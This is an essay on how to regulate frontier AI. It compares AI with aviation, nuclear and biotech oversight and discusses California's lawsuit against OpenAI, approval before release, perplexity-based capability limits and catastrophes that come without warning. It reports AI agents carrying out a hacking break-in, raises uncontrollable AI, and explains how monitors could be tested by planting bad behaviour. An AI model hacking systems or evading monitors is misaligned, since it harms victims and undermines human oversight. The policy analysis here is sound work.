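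California's response to the July break-in shows how slow enforcement after the fact can be. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued in mid-November. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI had inadequate safeguards and misled the public (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026).

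Aviation separates accident investigators from prosecutors so that people will talk. In California, one office does both jobs for AI incidents, which gives developers' lawyers a reason to disclose as little as possible. A board that investigated these incidents but could not sue would probably learn more.

### Approval before release

In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would go much further. Its five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace for the whole industry. Stanton reports that government agencies or licensed firms would test the most advanced models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, through "a well-defined administrative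 process".

A defined process would be better than the order of June 2026, which cut off every user of Fable 5 three days after its launch. But a power to stop training could recreate the worst feature of reactor licensing. If testers add a requirement when a run is nearly complete, the developer has already spent most of the money, just as a utility had when the NRC reviewed a nearly finished plant. Aviation's remedy would suit AI if the period were cut from five years to the length of a single training run, which lasts only months. Regulators could settle the tests when a run begins and apply new ones to the next model, except where they find a grave danger.

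Approval also needs a deadline, because the losses from a delay fall on the developer and its users, not on the agency. A three-month wait could cost a company of Anthropic's size about $1.6 billion.

Some delays do much less harm. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before using it in research to improve later models. Customers can use the model in the meantime, so the wait slows AI's improvement of itself without directly depriving them of anything. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic also put off starting its next model by at least six weeks, so it had no half-finished project losing value during the wait, and it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

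Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether because he thinks authoritarian states would then build it first. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but one public affairs professor told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation.

### Limits on how capable models may become

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Companies could raise a limit as safety methods improved, but only after showing that they had enough safeguards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as a way to keep building smarter AI without losing control of it. Common rules would also protect careful companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, according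 to OpenAI, pausing training in September had a "real competitive cost".

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

For two words with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, perplexity is the square root of 2 × 8, or 4. This is the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better.

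Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called perplexity an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Perplexity measures a model after pretraining, when it has learned from large amounts of text. Developers then teach the model to solve problems and write code through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. A limit on perplexity would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning.

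OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining score, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Inspectors can limit enriched uranium because a bomb needs either that or plutonium, but a developer limited on one measure of AI can improve a model in another way.

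The proposal doesn't specify a starting limit, an inspector or a penalty. Its promise that limits will rise is meant to prevent a rule with no stopping point, but it will do little until somebody defines "enough safeguards". American reactor regulators lacked an agreed standard for this, and their hearings dragged on. A perplexity limit would also do little to prevent misuse, since criminals can write malicious software with a model well below it.

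### When no warning comes first

Starting with strict rules and loosening them in response to evidence relies on evidence of danger arriving before a catastrophe. Airlines could learn from crashes because the industry survived each one. An engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody could control might not leave an industry able to do the same.

A record without disasters is weak evidence about the risk of rare ones. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 percent a year, the world would still have a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without one (0.99¹⁰). Such a record would therefore give a regulator little reason to loosen the rules.

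Aviation regulators could estimate the risk of rare disasters from smaller failures, without waiting for a crash. Suppose each engine of a twin-engined plane fails twice in 100,000 hours. On a seven-hour flight, the chance that one of them fails is about 0.00028. The chance that the other then fails during a three-hour diversion is about 0.00006. Multiplying the two gives about one double failure in 60 million flights. This assumes that the engines fail independently, which would not be true if contaminated fuel reached both.

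AI has no comparable list of parts with known failure rates. It does have near misses, such as the July break-in. But people can ignore near misses, so reporting systems help only if someone reads the reports and has the power and the will to act. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found 85 serious close calls between helicopters and airliners there in just over three years before the crash. The FAA also let the MAX keep flying after it estimated future crashes.

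AI may also leave less time to act, which is the strongest argument for slowing down. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. If he is right, the delay has a benefit that would not be visible in a record without accidents.

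The objection is much weaker when a rule is loosened by making it more precise. Anthropic stopped diverting most questions about symptoms and schoolwork because it could see they were harmless. That evidence was available within weeks, and Anthropic did not have to wait for an attack to get it. Guerra and Khlaaf oppose dropping the current radiation rules without well-tested replacements. A more precise filter would meet that standard if developers had already tested it against dangerous requests.

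Loosening a rule that guards against an unrecoverable disaster requires testing the protection directly. Scientists ran such a test before NIH relaxed its guidelines, by putting a mouse virus's DNA into bacteria. OpenAI wants the first capability limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A developer could test that by planting bad behaviour and counting how much of it the monitors catch. If the monitors catch all of 300 planted cases, the developer can be about 95 percent confident that they miss fewer than one in 100 cases of that kind. The test doesn't measure how well the monitors catch kinds of bad behaviour that nobody thought to plant.

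Without such a test, the possibility of a catastrophe that comes without warning could justify any restriction forever. Supporters of a strict rule should therefore have to name in advance the result that would persuade them to relax it. Where nobody can design a test, as may be true of AI help with making a pathogen, a narrow restriction that gives vetted scientists access would block far fewer beneficial uses than a limit on every model.
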